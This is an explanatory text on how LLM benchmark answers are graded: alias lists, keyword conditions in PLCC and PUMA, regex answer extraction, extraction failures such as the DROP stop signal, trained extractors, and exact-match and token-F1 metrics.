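An answer key can list several names for one answer, as with *Kraków* and *Cracow*. If r is the response and A is this alias list, exact match becomes

EM(r, A) = max over all a in A of EM(r, a)

where EM(r, a) is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. One matching name is enough.

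Researchers met this problem well before chatbots. SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, had people write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer was a stretch of text from that paragraph. One recorded answer is often enough if the system reads the same paragraph. Later systems had to search all of Wikipedia and could find the right person under another name. Natural Questions, which consists of real queries to a search engine, includes "Who is the Chief Executive Officer of Apple?" with *Timothy Donald Cook* as the only accepted answer. Exact match therefore rejected *Tim Cook*. (The question also lacks a date.)

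Some datasets record several answers per question. Natural Questions has 1.74 on average, but these come from different people highlighting different words in the same passage, such as *Lenin* and *Chairman Lenin*, with no attempt to list every name for him. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, goes further by including aliases taken from Wikipedia.

Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber measured how much such lists matter in *What's in a Name?* (2021). They used TriviaQA's published aliases and took aliases for the other two datasets from Freebase, a large database of people, places and things. They graded the same system with the short and the long lists. To check whether the longer lists accepted wrong answers, they read 50 responses per dataset whose grade had changed from wrong to correct.

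| Dataset | Answers per question, before and after | Exact match, before and after | Valid changes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.0 → 14.0 | 49.9% → 54.7% | 50 |
| Natural Questions | 1.7 → 13.0 | 34.9% → 36.4% | 48 |
| SQuAD | 1.0 → 5.6 | 18.9% → 19.6% | 47 |

TriviaQA gained the most because 93% of its answers are named entities. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, aliases from Wikipedia raised the score by 4.8 points, while aliases from Freebase raised it by 2.4.

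An alias that is right in general can be wrong for a particular question. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, which is *the people's club*. The database lists *Everton F. C.* as an alias of that nickname, so an expanded key would accept the club's ordinary name as its nickname. Another question asks "What city in France did the torch relay start at?", and the database lists *France* as an alias of *Paris*. Someone should therefore check automatically collected aliases against the question before adding them to a key.

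Alias lists also go out of date as things get new names. *CFMatch* (2024) therefore recommends taking current aliases from Wikipedia, and its grading program can look up additional names for both the reference answer and the response. Users can turn the lookup off to save resources.

TriviaQA and Natural Questions are still in use, and *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) scores both by exact match. *Return or Revise?* (2026) instead gives the alias list to a language model, which can also accept equivalent names missing from the list. The paper instructs the model to reject answers that are broader or narrower than the listed ones. Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, told their human graders that they could accept a response that contained everything in the reference answer and more. Question writers have to choose a policy on broader and narrower answers, because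 a model asked for a country can easily reply with a city.

### Conditions in place of a list

An alias list becomes unwieldy once the answer is a sentence or consists of several facts. The Polish linguistic and cultural competency benchmark, or PLCC, whose grading program the first section described, uses conditions instead. About half of its 600 questions are closed, meaning that the model chooses, matches or filters given items. The rest mostly call for one sentence with a specific fact or set of facts. Nearly all come with instructions to answer briefly and without comment. Dadas and colleagues define four types of condition:

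| Condition | What the response has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Include | Every listed expression occurs, or one of its alternatives |
| Exclude | None of the listed expressions occurs |
| Order | The listed expressions occur, and their first occurrences are in the listed order |
| Regex | At least one string in the response matches a regular expression |

The first three normally work on lemmatised text, but the author can turn lemmatisation off if a question is about a particular form of a word. Regex conditions always use the original response. A response has to meet every condition to score.

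An include condition can express any formula in conjunctive normal form, which is a series of clauses joined by AND, where each clause is a series of alternatives joined by OR. A sample task from *PUMA*, PLCC's successor from August 2026, shows a medieval fortress and asks who built it and in what year the Kingdom of Poland took it over. The key is

Include([Krzyżacy, Zakon Krzyżacki], 1457)

The square brackets enclose two Polish names for the Teutonic Knights. In logical form, this means (*Krzyżacy* OR *Zakon Krzyżacki*) AND *1457*.

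The author can also set a minimum and a maximum number of expressions to find. For "Name two countries that border Poland", the key could list all seven neighbours and require exactly two of them. But the program counts only listed countries, so "Germany, Slovakia and Hungary" passes, although Hungary does not border Poland. An exclude condition would have to list Hungary and every other likely mistake.

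For closed questions, such a list is easy to write because the author knows all the wrong options. In another PUMA task, the model gets an audio monologue in the Silesian dialect and has to pick the true statements about it from a list of six. The key includes B, C and F and excludes A, D and E. Without the exclusions, a model could get the point by listing all six letters. The model is also told to return only the letters. This matters because *a* is a common Polish conjunction, and in a longer reply the program would mistake it for the excluded option A after converting the text to lower case.

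Order conditions have a similar weakness. If a model repeats the items in their original order before sorting them, the program finds each item's first occurrence in the unsorted list and rejects a correct answer. PUMA's sample sorting tasks therefore include an instruction to give only the sorted list.

Regex conditions can accept answers that nobody has listed. The author can set how many matches the response must contain, require them to be the same length, and have the program look each one up in a Polish dictionary. This would suit a task like "Give three Polish words of equal length that begin with *prze*", which has too many correct answers to list.

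### What PUMA changed

PUMA has 900 tasks based on images, recordings and documents. It keeps the four conditions for its question-answering tasks and adds specialised measures for transcribing speech, reading text from images and extracting data from documents. The main result, now called the strict score, is still either 0 or 1. But every rule also produces a soft score between 0 and 1, which shows how close a failed response came to passing.

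For an include condition, the soft score is the share of required expressions that occur in the response. For an exclude condition, it is the share of forbidden expressions that do not occur. For an order condition, it is the share of all pairs of expected items that appear in the right order. If the correct order is A, B, D, C and the model answers A, B, C, D, one of the six pairs (C and D) is in the wrong order, so the soft score is 5/6, or about 0.83, while the strict score is 0.

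The best model tested on the whole benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a strict score of 79.7% and a soft score of 87.5%. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 had 30.2% and 50.6%. MiMo's much larger gap between the two scores suggests that many of its failures were partly right, but soft scores are hard to compare across rules. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" gets full marks on an exclude condition. *PUMA* treats soft scores as auxiliary because their distribution depends on the type of rule.

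### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark asks, "Who discovered polonium, and in what year?" Marie Skłodowska-Curie and her husband Pierre Curie discovered it in 1898, so the first version of the key might be

(Curie OR Skłodowska) AND 1898

This covers many phrasings, but it also accepts "not Curie but Becquerel, in 1898". Henri Becquerel had discovered radioactivity two years earlier, so a model could plausibly confuse him with Curie. The author adds a condition that excludes *Becquerel*.

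| Response | Correct? | First key | Key that excludes *Becquerel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie and Pierre Curie, 1898 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Not Curie but Becquerel, in 1898 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Marie and Pierre Curie, in 1898, while studying the rays that Becquerel had found | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| Curie found radium in 1898, but Rutherford found polonium | No | Accepts | Accepts |

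The exclusion removes one false positive and creates a false negative. It also does nothing about Rutherford, whom the author did not think of. These errors arise because the key checks only which words occur, not how they relate to each other. Malec's *On the Use of Regular Expressions and Exact-text Matching* (2022) gives a similar example from language tests for students. A pattern that looks for *bike*, *vehicle*, *two* and *wheel* accepts "Bikes are not vehicles with two wheels" and rejects "A bike has one front and one rear wheel."

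It is better to change the question, for example by ending it with "Reply with only the discoverers' surname and the year". A model that credits Becquerel should then write "Becquerel, 1898", which the first key rejects without any exclusion, and a correct reply doesn't need to mention him. Some models will ignore the instruction, so the key can still fail, but far fewer responses will be long.

Because the question asks only for the surname, the key would accept a response that credits Pierre Curie but not Marie. If the answer must include both people, the question should ask for both first names and the key should require each in a separate clause. The question also asks for two facts but is worth only one point, so a model that names the Curies but gives the wrong year scores zero, the same as one that gets both wrong. Splitting the question in two would separate these cases.

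### Revising a key from real responses

Authors need to test a key on real responses before relying on it. PUMA's annotators did this while writing the tasks and again in a final review. Three of them read logs from several models, looking for unclear questions and faulty rules. They replaced 28 of the 900 tasks and substantially revised another 57, so almost one task in ten needed major changes even though its author had already tried it on models.

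The reviewers worked from criteria set in advance. Each question had to allow unambiguous grading rules, depend on the attached image, recording or document, differ from all other questions, and avoid knowledge that would soon be out of date. They did not change or remove questions based on whether models could answer them. Haas and colleagues, by contrast, removed questions that leading models all answered correctly, to leave room for improvement. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6 and made the final test depend on which models they used for the selection.

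Even a careful review can fit an answer key to the models used in it, because the reviewers see those models' phrasing. A later audit of PUMA hints at this. The annotators read every rejected response to the 600 question-answering tasks in four runs and found 17 that were correct, between 3 and 6 per run. Stronger models give more correct answers that a key could reject, so it makes more sense to compare the share of correct answers rejected. If every accepted response was right, the key rejected 3 of 483 correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.6%) and 4 of 179 from MiMo-V2.5 (2.2%). The paper names Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models used in the review, but not MiMo. With so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. The audit also skipped accepted responses, so it could not find wrong answers that the key had accepted.

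The following procedure reduces the risk of fitting a key to one model:

1. Before reading any responses, write down what a correct answer must contain and how precise it must be.
2. Collect responses from models of different sizes and from different developers. Set aside the responses of at least two models for a final test, and hide the models' names in the rest.
3. Judge each response before looking at the grader's verdict. With keyword conditions, this has to include the accepted responses. A list of exact answers can only err by rejecting, unless the list itself contains a mistake. In an example by Malec, where four of ten different responses match such a list, a person needs to check only the other six.
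4. Find the cause of each wrong verdict before changing the key. If the question is ambiguous, reword it and collect new responses. If the reference answer looks wrong, go back to the sources.
5. Make each change as general as the error. If one model's "Tim Cook" shows that a short name is missing, look for missing short names in every question about a person.
6. Run the new key on all the saved responses and read every one whose verdict has changed. A new exclusion may have started to reject correct answers, as in the polonium example.
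7. Test the key on the responses that were set aside. If it wrongly rejects a larger share of correct answers from these models than from the others, it is probably still too close to the wording of the models used for the revision. Any further changes call for a fresh set of responses.
8. Give the key a version number and regrade every model with it, including those already on the leaderboard. Malec's testing system for schools does the same with students: when a teacher accepts a new answer, the change applies to everyone who gave it.

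## Extracting the answer with regular expressions

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader will reject a correct response if it compares the key with the wrong part of the response. This can easily happen when a model writes a page of reasoning before its answer, even if the answer is only an option letter.

### A fixed phrase and its fallbacks

Usually, the prompt tells the model to end with a fixed phrase, and the program searches the response for that phrase. If the phrase is missing, the program tries looser patterns in turn. MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, is a typical example. Its prompt asks the model to think step by step and finish with "the answer is" and a letter. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, list the patterns in the order in which the program tries them:

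1. `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?` looks for the requested phrase.
2. `.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])` accepts "Answer: C", with or without a space after the colon.
3. `\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)` takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone.
4. If all of these fail, the program picks a letter at random.

A random choice gives the model some credit for an answer that the program could not read. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the questions, each with k options, and the program fails to read a share u of its responses. If these failures are equally common among right and wrong answers, the expected score is

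(1 − u) × a + u/k

With a = 80%, u = 20% and k = 10, this comes to 66%, so the model loses 14 points to extraction. Giving unreadable responses zero would make the score 64%. Neither score shows whether the model or the program failed, so a grader should count "no answer found" separately from "wrong answer".

How often the program uses its fallbacks depends on the model. Nowak and colleagues ran 13 open models on MMLU-Pro with the options in various orders. They asked for the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter. They therefore adapted the patterns and replaced the random choice with the last sentence of the response. The table shows which step found the answer for five of the models.

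| Model | Requested phrase | "Answer:" | Option text anywhere | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.75% | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.81% | 0.00% | 0.88% | 3.30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82% | 3.42% | 1.12% | 3.64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75% | 2.73% | 3.74% | 9.78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75% | 1.92% | 8.24% | 17.09% |

Ten of the 13 models used the requested phrase in more than 95% of their responses. These percentages count any pattern match, including matches to the wrong text. The two DeepSeek models often left out spaces, which made their answers hard to extract. A later section covers *BERT-as-a-Judge*, which measured parsing failures across 36 models.

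### Running a pattern by hand

In the pattern `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`, the words `answer is` and the space after them match exactly that text. `\(?` matches an opening bracket if there is one, and the backslash marks it as an ordinary bracket rather than the start of a capture group. `([A-J])` captures one capital letter from A to J, and `\)?` matches a closing bracket if there is one. The program tries each position in the response from left to right and stops at the first one where the whole pattern fits.

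| Response | What happens after "answer is" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `The answer is (C).` | The program skips the bracket and captures the letter | C |
| `The answer is **C**.` | The next character is an asterisk, which the pattern does not allow | Nothing |
| `The answer is Berlin.` | B lies between A and J, and nothing in the pattern requires the word to end there | B |
| `The answer is Paris.` | P is outside the range | Nothing |
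| `The answer is B. No, that ignores friction, so the answer is D.` | The pattern already fits at B, so the program never reaches D | B |

The Berlin error can lower or raise a model's score. If Berlin is the text of option D and D is correct, the model loses a point it earned. If B is correct, the model gains a point for a wrong answer.

When the pattern finds nothing, the program tries looser ones, such as a search for the last stand-alone capital letter. For `The answer is **C**.`, this search correctly returns C. But if the model adds "I checked this twice", the search returns the pronoun *I*, which is also the label of the ninth option. A looser pattern can therefore extract a wrong answer where the first pattern found none.

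Each of these errors has a simple repair, and each repair causes new errors.

| Error | Repair | What the repair breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type hides the letter | Allow asterisks: `answer is \**\(?([A-J])` | `The answer is **Berlin**` used to return nothing and now returns B |
| *Berlin* returns B | Require the end of a word: `answer is \(?([A-J])\b` | "The answer is CBecause…", with a missing space, used to return C and now returns nothing |
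| The program misses a correction | Take the last match | "The answer is D. Without friction, the answer is B" used to return D and now returns B |

In the first repair, `\*` matches a literal asterisk, and the second `*` means "any number of these, including none". The second repair still leaves some errors. "The answer is E. coli" returns E, because the full stop ends the word. "The answer is Berlin" no longer returns the wrong letter, but the program cannot match Berlin to option D without the list of options.

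### First match or last match

Taking the first match works when the model states its answer once and then stops. It also works for base models that answer the question, then invent another and answer that as well, as they often do. The last match would belong to the invented question. Reasoning models are more likely to propose an answer, reject it and settle on another, so the last match suits them better.

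One way to take the last match is to collect every match and keep the final one. Another is to put `.*` in front of the pattern, as MMLU-Pro does in its search for "Answer:", but this finds only the last match on the first line that contains one. Like `+`, `*` matches as much as it can, but `.*` stops at the end of the line. If a model writes "Answer: B" on one line and "Correction. Answer: D" on the next, the program returns B. If both are on the same line, it returns D.

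In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared five extraction rules on MMLU, using five open reasoning models. One rule took the last stand-alone capital letter from A to D. In one response from Qwen3-32B, that letter was a C used as a unit of measurement in the text of an option. Another rule searched for statements such as "B is the correct answer". This can fail when a question asks which statement is *not* correct, because the model may call several options correct while looking for the one that isn't.

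The choice of rule also changed the rankings. Qwen3-8B came first of the five models under the strictest rule and under one that matched a letter in brackets. Qwen3-14B came first under two rules that Jo and colleagues had refined. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not come first under any of these four rules. All four took the last match, so a tester who reports only "last match" leaves out a detail that can change the rankings.

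### Strict and flexible extraction of numbers

Numbers call for different patterns because there is no short list of possible answers. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, marks the final answer in its sample solutions with four hash signs. The lm-eval library reports two scores for it, *strict-match* and *flexible-extract*. Strict extraction accepts only a number in the expected closing format, whereas flexible extraction takes the last number in the response. Libraries that train models have similar modes. In Oumi, one such library, the strict pattern amounts to

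`#### (-?[0-9.,]+)`

The `-?` allows a minus sign, and the square brackets allow digits, full stops and commas. When run by hand, the pattern returns 18 for "#### 18" but nothing for "#### $18", because the brackets don't include the dollar sign. For "#### 18." it returns "18.", and the comparison step has to remove the full stop. According to a comment in the code, the strict mode also tests the model's formatting.

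Flexible extraction handles responses that lack the hash signs, but the last number isn't always the answer. If the question asks how many eggs are left and the model ends with "18 eggs, enough for 3 days", the last number is 3. Taking the first number would return 18 here, but 24 for "She collects 24 eggs, uses 6 and has 18 left". Searching for a number followed by *eggs* also returns 18 for the first response, but it needs a new pattern for each question and misses "18 of them". It is safer to search for the hash signs first and use the last number only if they are missing, although responses without them can still produce the wrong number.

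Some programs also search only part of the response. XTuner, another training library, searches only the last 300 characters, because regexes can be slow on long texts. If a model adds a long explanation after its answer, the answer can fall outside those 300 characters.

Jo and colleagues' results on GSM8K show how much the extraction rule matters. The last column comes from a separate condition in which the prompt also asked for a format recommended for mathematics.

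| Model | Strict | Flexible | Recommended format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 33.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.7% | 33.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7% | 19.3% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.0% | 69.2% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% |

Most of these models can solve nearly all the problems, but the scores in the first column are too low to show it. The flexible rule also does badly on the Qwen3 models, which may be because of the exact pattern lm-eval uses, `(-?[$0-9.,]{2,})|(-?[0-9]+)`. The vertical bar means "or" and `{2,}` means "two or more", so the part before the bar matches any run of two or more dollar signs, digits, full stops and commas. Many models put their final formula between pairs of dollar signs, which mark mathematics in the typesetting language LaTeX. In such a response, the closing `$$` counts as the last number.

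The LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, which draws a frame around its contents, can also mark the final answer. The evaluation library EvalScope uses this format for GSM8K answers. It works well for whole numbers, but LaTeX fractions contain braces too. The pattern `\\boxed\{(.+?)\}` extracts only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, because the question mark after `+` makes it match as few characters as possible, so it stops at the first closing brace. Without the question mark, it runs to the last closing brace on the line, which is right here but wrong if more braces follow the answer. A regular expression in the strict mathematical sense cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so a reliable program counts the braces instead.

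### Answers cut off before extraction

A regular expression can't extract an answer if the response was cut off before the answer appeared. Programs that generate responses often use a stop signal, a string that ends the response as soon as it appears. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, an article from late 2023, explains how a badly chosen stop signal spoiled the scores on DROP, a test in which models must find facts in a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with them. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests.

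The stop signal was a full stop, so a model writing 12.25 was cut off after "12". None of the five models that the investigators examined closely had any decimal answer marked correct.

The same signal also let some responses run too long. The prompt contained sample questions, and strong models copied its layout by writing the answer, leaving a blank line and starting a new passage. The program stopped them only at the first full stop in that passage. DROP gives partial credit for overlapping words, so the extra text lowered the score, and models that imitated the examples well could score lower than models that didn't.

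The third fault was in normalisation. The program converted numbers to a standard form, so the reference answer 10 became 10.0. But it split the text only at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. When a line break followed the model's 10, the program treated the number and the next word as one piece and left the number unchanged, so it didn't match 10.0.

Hugging Face tried cutting the saved responses at the first line break, and the new scores agreed much better with the models' results on other tests, but this could not restore the missing decimals. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the response had the right digits before the decimal point. Many other responses ended in a number that the program might have cut short. The company estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples and removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. The problem arose even though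 the lm-eval code had closely followed DROP's official program.

Extraction can also fail when a reasoning model reaches the limit on response length. Jo and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU responses ended before the model had finished reasoning, mostly because it was repeating itself. For three of the five models, the best extraction rule found no answer in 31% to 55% of these unfinished responses. A rule that took any capital letter late in the response found an answer far more often, but most of the letters it found were wrong.

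### What a required format costs

Requiring a set format avoids many extraction errors, but the score then depends partly on whether the model follows instructions. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, Open LLM Leaderboard user ChuckMcSneed asked why this model had scored so low on MATH, a set of competition problems. The leaderboard's staff replied that it had not used the required closing sentence, "Final Answer: The final answer is …. I hope it is correct." Correct answers in any other format did not count.

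The staff defended this rule because the prompt contained solved examples that ended with this sentence, and they expected a capable model to learn the format from them. They had noticed that heavily instruction-tuned models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, were losing this ability. They acknowledged the drawback and were considering a looser rule that would focus on mathematics.

A score labelled "mathematics" should not mix mathematical ability with the skill of copying a format from examples. Reporting a strict and a flexible score side by side helps to separate the two, provided that the flexible rule works. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B's flexible score of 33.3% would have suggested weak arithmetic, although the model could solve more than 90% of the problems.

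Format instructions can also change the answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 regexes, each of which returned its first match, against human labels for 1,000 responses to multiple-choice questions. It also varied how tightly the prompt constrained the answer. Rule-based extraction often underestimated the models. Tighter constraints made answers easier to extract, but models reasoned better when they could write freely, so asking for only a letter may produce worse answers.

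A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and prescribe only the format of the last line. Some responses will still name several options without choosing between them. The simplest policy is to record that these responses gave no valid answer. Taking the first or last option instead would make the verdict depend on the order in which the model mentioned them.

### Training a model to extract answers

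Another approach is to replace the patterns with a model trained only to extract answers. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) first applied the regexes of three evaluation libraries to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, keeping the prompts and other settings the same. The scores were 80.3% with lm-eval, 77.0% with OpenCompass and 2.2% with UltraEval.

To build an alternative, Yu and colleagues collected responses from more than ten models and labelled the final answer in each. GPT-4 labelled the training data twice with different prompts, and people relabelled the responses where the two labels differed and all the mathematics responses. People labelled the test data in two rounds. Yu and colleagues then trained 19 small models to read a question, a response and the range of possible answers, and to return the final answer or "no valid answer".

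The main comparison used 4,482 responses to tasks that were not in the training data and whose prompts did not prescribe a closing phrase. The table shows how often each method extracted the right answer for the two types of task that every library could handle.

| Extractor | Option letters | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass regexes | 77.5% | 68.1% |
| lm-eval regexes | 65.9% | 20.9% |
| UltraEval regexes | 59.5% | 17.8% |
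| GPT-4 with a prompt | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The regexes did better on a separate test set whose prompts prescribed a closing phrase. lm-eval extracted 75.0% of the mathematical answers in that set correctly. The two sets also used different tasks, so the closing phrase may not explain the whole difference.

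Many extraction errors did not change the verdict. OpenCompass extracted 74.4% of answers correctly overall, but 88.7% of its verdicts were right. When a response is wrong, the program can extract the wrong text, or nothing, and still correctly mark the response wrong. Extraction errors therefore lower strong models' scores more, because more of their answers are correct. The larger xFinder model extracted 95.2% of answers correctly and got 97.6% of verdicts right.

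This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since both the tested models and GPT-4 are far behind current ones. It also favoured the trained extractors, because they had learned from thousands of examples what Yu and colleagues counted as a final answer, whereas GPT-4 had only a prompt. Molfese and colleagues later tested extractors based on language models, including xFinder, and found that they made systematic errors of their own, so a trained extractor needs to be checked against human labels just as a regex does.

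### Asking the model again

Jo and colleagues proposed Answer Regeneration, a method that needs no training. The program gives the tested model the original question and its own whole response, adds the word "Answer:" and has the model continue with its reasoning mode switched off. For multiple-choice questions, the program compares the probabilities of the options at this point, as in likelihood scoring. For other questions, the model writes a short answer, and a simple rule can remove any remaining LaTeX.

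The table compares this method with the best extraction rule for each model.

| Model | MMLU: best rule | MMLU: regenerated | GSM8K: best rule | GSM8K: regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 85.8% | 91.1% |

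Regeneration won nine of the ten comparisons, even though Jo and colleagues picked the best rule for each model after seeing the scores. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size on both tests. Jo and colleagues regard this order as a sign of accuracy, but it is weak evidence because a larger model is not always better.

A higher score doesn't prove that the extraction is better either, because the extra step could give the model a second chance to answer the question, when only its first answer should be graded. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer sometimes differs from the one stated in the response. They read 300 MMLU responses for which the rule and the regeneration disagreed, and regeneration matched their own reading much more often than the rule did.

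They also had other models regenerate the answers. When Gemma-3-1B did this for Qwen3-32B's responses, the score was 86.9%, almost the same as when Qwen3-32B regenerated its own answers. Gemma-3-1B is so small that it could hardly have reached this score without reading the answers in the responses. But for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score rose from 68.8% to 72.5% when Qwen3-8B regenerated the answers. Qwen3-8B is the stronger model and may have supplied some of the answers itself. Jo and colleagues recommend having the tested model regenerate its own answers, so that any gain from a second attempt at least comes from the model being tested. The method requires one more model call per question, with the full reasoning included in the input.

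### A simple rule that beat trained models

More recent evidence shows that a trained model does not always beat a rule. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) wanted to assign each response to one of the given options or to "none". Their rule splits every option into words and numbers and checks what share of them occurs in the response, rather than looking for a closing phrase. It picks the option with the largest share, or "none" if there is a tie or nothing matches.

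A question might have the options "1. never or seldom", "2.", "3. sometimes", "4." and "5. very often". The response "The best response is 'sometimes 3'" then gives option 3 the full score of 1, because it contains both *3* and *sometimes*, and gives every other option 0. If a response names options 1 and 3 in full, both score 1, and the tie correctly gives "none".

The rule mislabels some responses. The response "1. sometimes" mixes two options, so people should label it "none". But option 1 scores only ¼, since one of its four parts occurs, while option 3 scores ½, so the rule picks option 3. Numerical options also cause ties. For example, one question about the pH of lemon juice has 0, 2 and 14 among its options. The response "About 2, on a scale from 0 to 14" contains all three, so the rule returns "none".

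Stroligo and colleagues compared this rule with encoders, small language models that label text instead of writing it. They trained the encoders on more than 35,000 examples, most built from templates such as "The evidence strongly supports" followed by an option. Each encoder estimated the probability that a response matched each option, and the most probable option counted as the answer. Four people labelled the test data, which were real responses from five to eight models per dataset.

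| Test data | Responses | Options | Share labelled "none" | Accuracy of the main encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological questionnaire | 1,068 | 5 | 10% | 90% |
| ARC | 481 | 4 | 3% | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 498 | 2–10 | 22% | 65% |

The rule performed best overall, ran far faster than the encoders and needed no training. The encoders came closest on the questionnaire, where one variant matched the rule at 96%, but the same variant scored only 60% on ARC and 59% on MMLU-Pro.

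This conflicts with the xFinder results less than it seems to. The xFinder models were larger and were trained on real responses, whereas these encoders were trained mostly on templates. The libraries' regexes mostly searched for a phrase around the answer, while Stroligo and colleagues' rule searched for the options themselves, so it could recognise an answer in any sentence. The labelling may also have favoured the rule. Stroligo and colleagues removed the responses on which people disagreed, fewer than 10% of the total, and they note that more lenient labels might have helped the encoders.

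For multiple-choice questions with distinctive options, it therefore makes sense to try searching for the options before training an extractor. For free-form questions, which have no options, a grader can search the whole response for the accepted answers, as PLCC and PUMA do.

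## Comparing the extracted answer with the reference

After extraction, the grader must decide whether the model's answer agrees with the reference answer. Some rules require identical text, while others accept small differences or mathematically equal values. The table shows the results of five text rules on the same answers, which were first lowercased and stripped of punctuation and articles. Token F1 and ROUGE-L measure similarity from 0 to 1. Edit distance counts differences, so 0 means identical.

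| Reference | Model's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Substring | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 34 |
| July 4, 1960 | 4 July 1960 | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4 |
| July 4, 1960 | July 4, 1961 | No | Rejects | Rejects | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Niger | Nigeria | No | Rejects | Accepts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
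| 1948 | 1949 | No | Rejects | Rejects | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of these rules can accept both correct answers and reject all three wrong ones, whatever pass mark the grader uses.

### Exact match

Exact match usually uses the normalisation steps from SQuAD, which convert text to lowercase and remove punctuation, extra spaces and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*. "The Eiffel Tower!" becomes `eiffel tower` and matches "Eiffel Tower". *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a paper on AI agents, still uses these steps for TriviaQA and for NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions that supplies no article to read.

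This rule mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, tested it with DROP's official grader. In answers that had earned full marks, they changed only a regional spelling, such as *color* to *colour*, or the order of a written date. Of the 12 altered answers, 4 still matched. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the match rate runs from 36 to 92 percentage points.

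Normalisation can also make different answers identical. Deleting punctuation turns 3.5 into 35 and -5 into 5, and removing articles turns *vitamin A* into *vitamin*. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026), which tests models on chemistry, replaces most punctuation with spaces instead. *S-block* then matches *s block*, whereas SQuAD's steps turn it into `sblock`, which does not match. But *U.S.* becomes `u s` and no longer matches *US*.

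### Substring inclusion

A substring rule accepts an answer if the reference occurs anywhere inside it. This works for the sentence about Michael Jordan, but it also accepts *Nigeria* when the reference is *Niger*. Requiring whole words fixes that error, though "not 1995 but 1993" would still pass when the reference is 1995. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* requires whole words and also marks any response longer than 14 words as wrong. The limit stops a model from scoring by listing many candidates, but it also rejects longer correct answers.

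Papers sometimes use a different name for this rule. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports "Exact Match" on TriviaQA, but counts a response as correct if a listed alias appears in its first 100 characters. The Jordan sentence would pass this test and fail SQuAD's, so two scores labelled "exact match" may not be comparable.

Some graders also accept an answer that occurs inside the reference. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents built from small models, describes a rule for SimpleQA that accepts a match in either direction. It accepts "Curie" for "Marie Curie", but also "19" for "1948". An empty answer would also pass unless the program excludes it, because the empty string is part of every string.

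### Token F1 and ROUGE-L

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The tokens here are always whole words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

F1 = 2 × (number of shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Word-level F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. It compares two texts, whereas SimpleQA's F1 combines two percentages for a whole test.

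The Jordan sentence has seven words after normalisation and shares one with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.25. The wrong date and its reference have three words each and share two, so the F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. A wrong answer can therefore score more than twice as much as a correct one that is longer than necessary. *H-Mem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, tries to avoid this by shortening each answer with a prompt before computing F1. The score then also depends on how well the shortening works.

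Token F1 ignores word order, so "4 July 1960" gets full marks if the reference is "July 4, 1960", but "Poland invaded Germany" also gets full marks if the reference is "Germany invaded Poland". In Nayeem and Rafiei's test on DROP, answers with reordered dates kept their full F1, while those with a different spelling lost 46 points on average.

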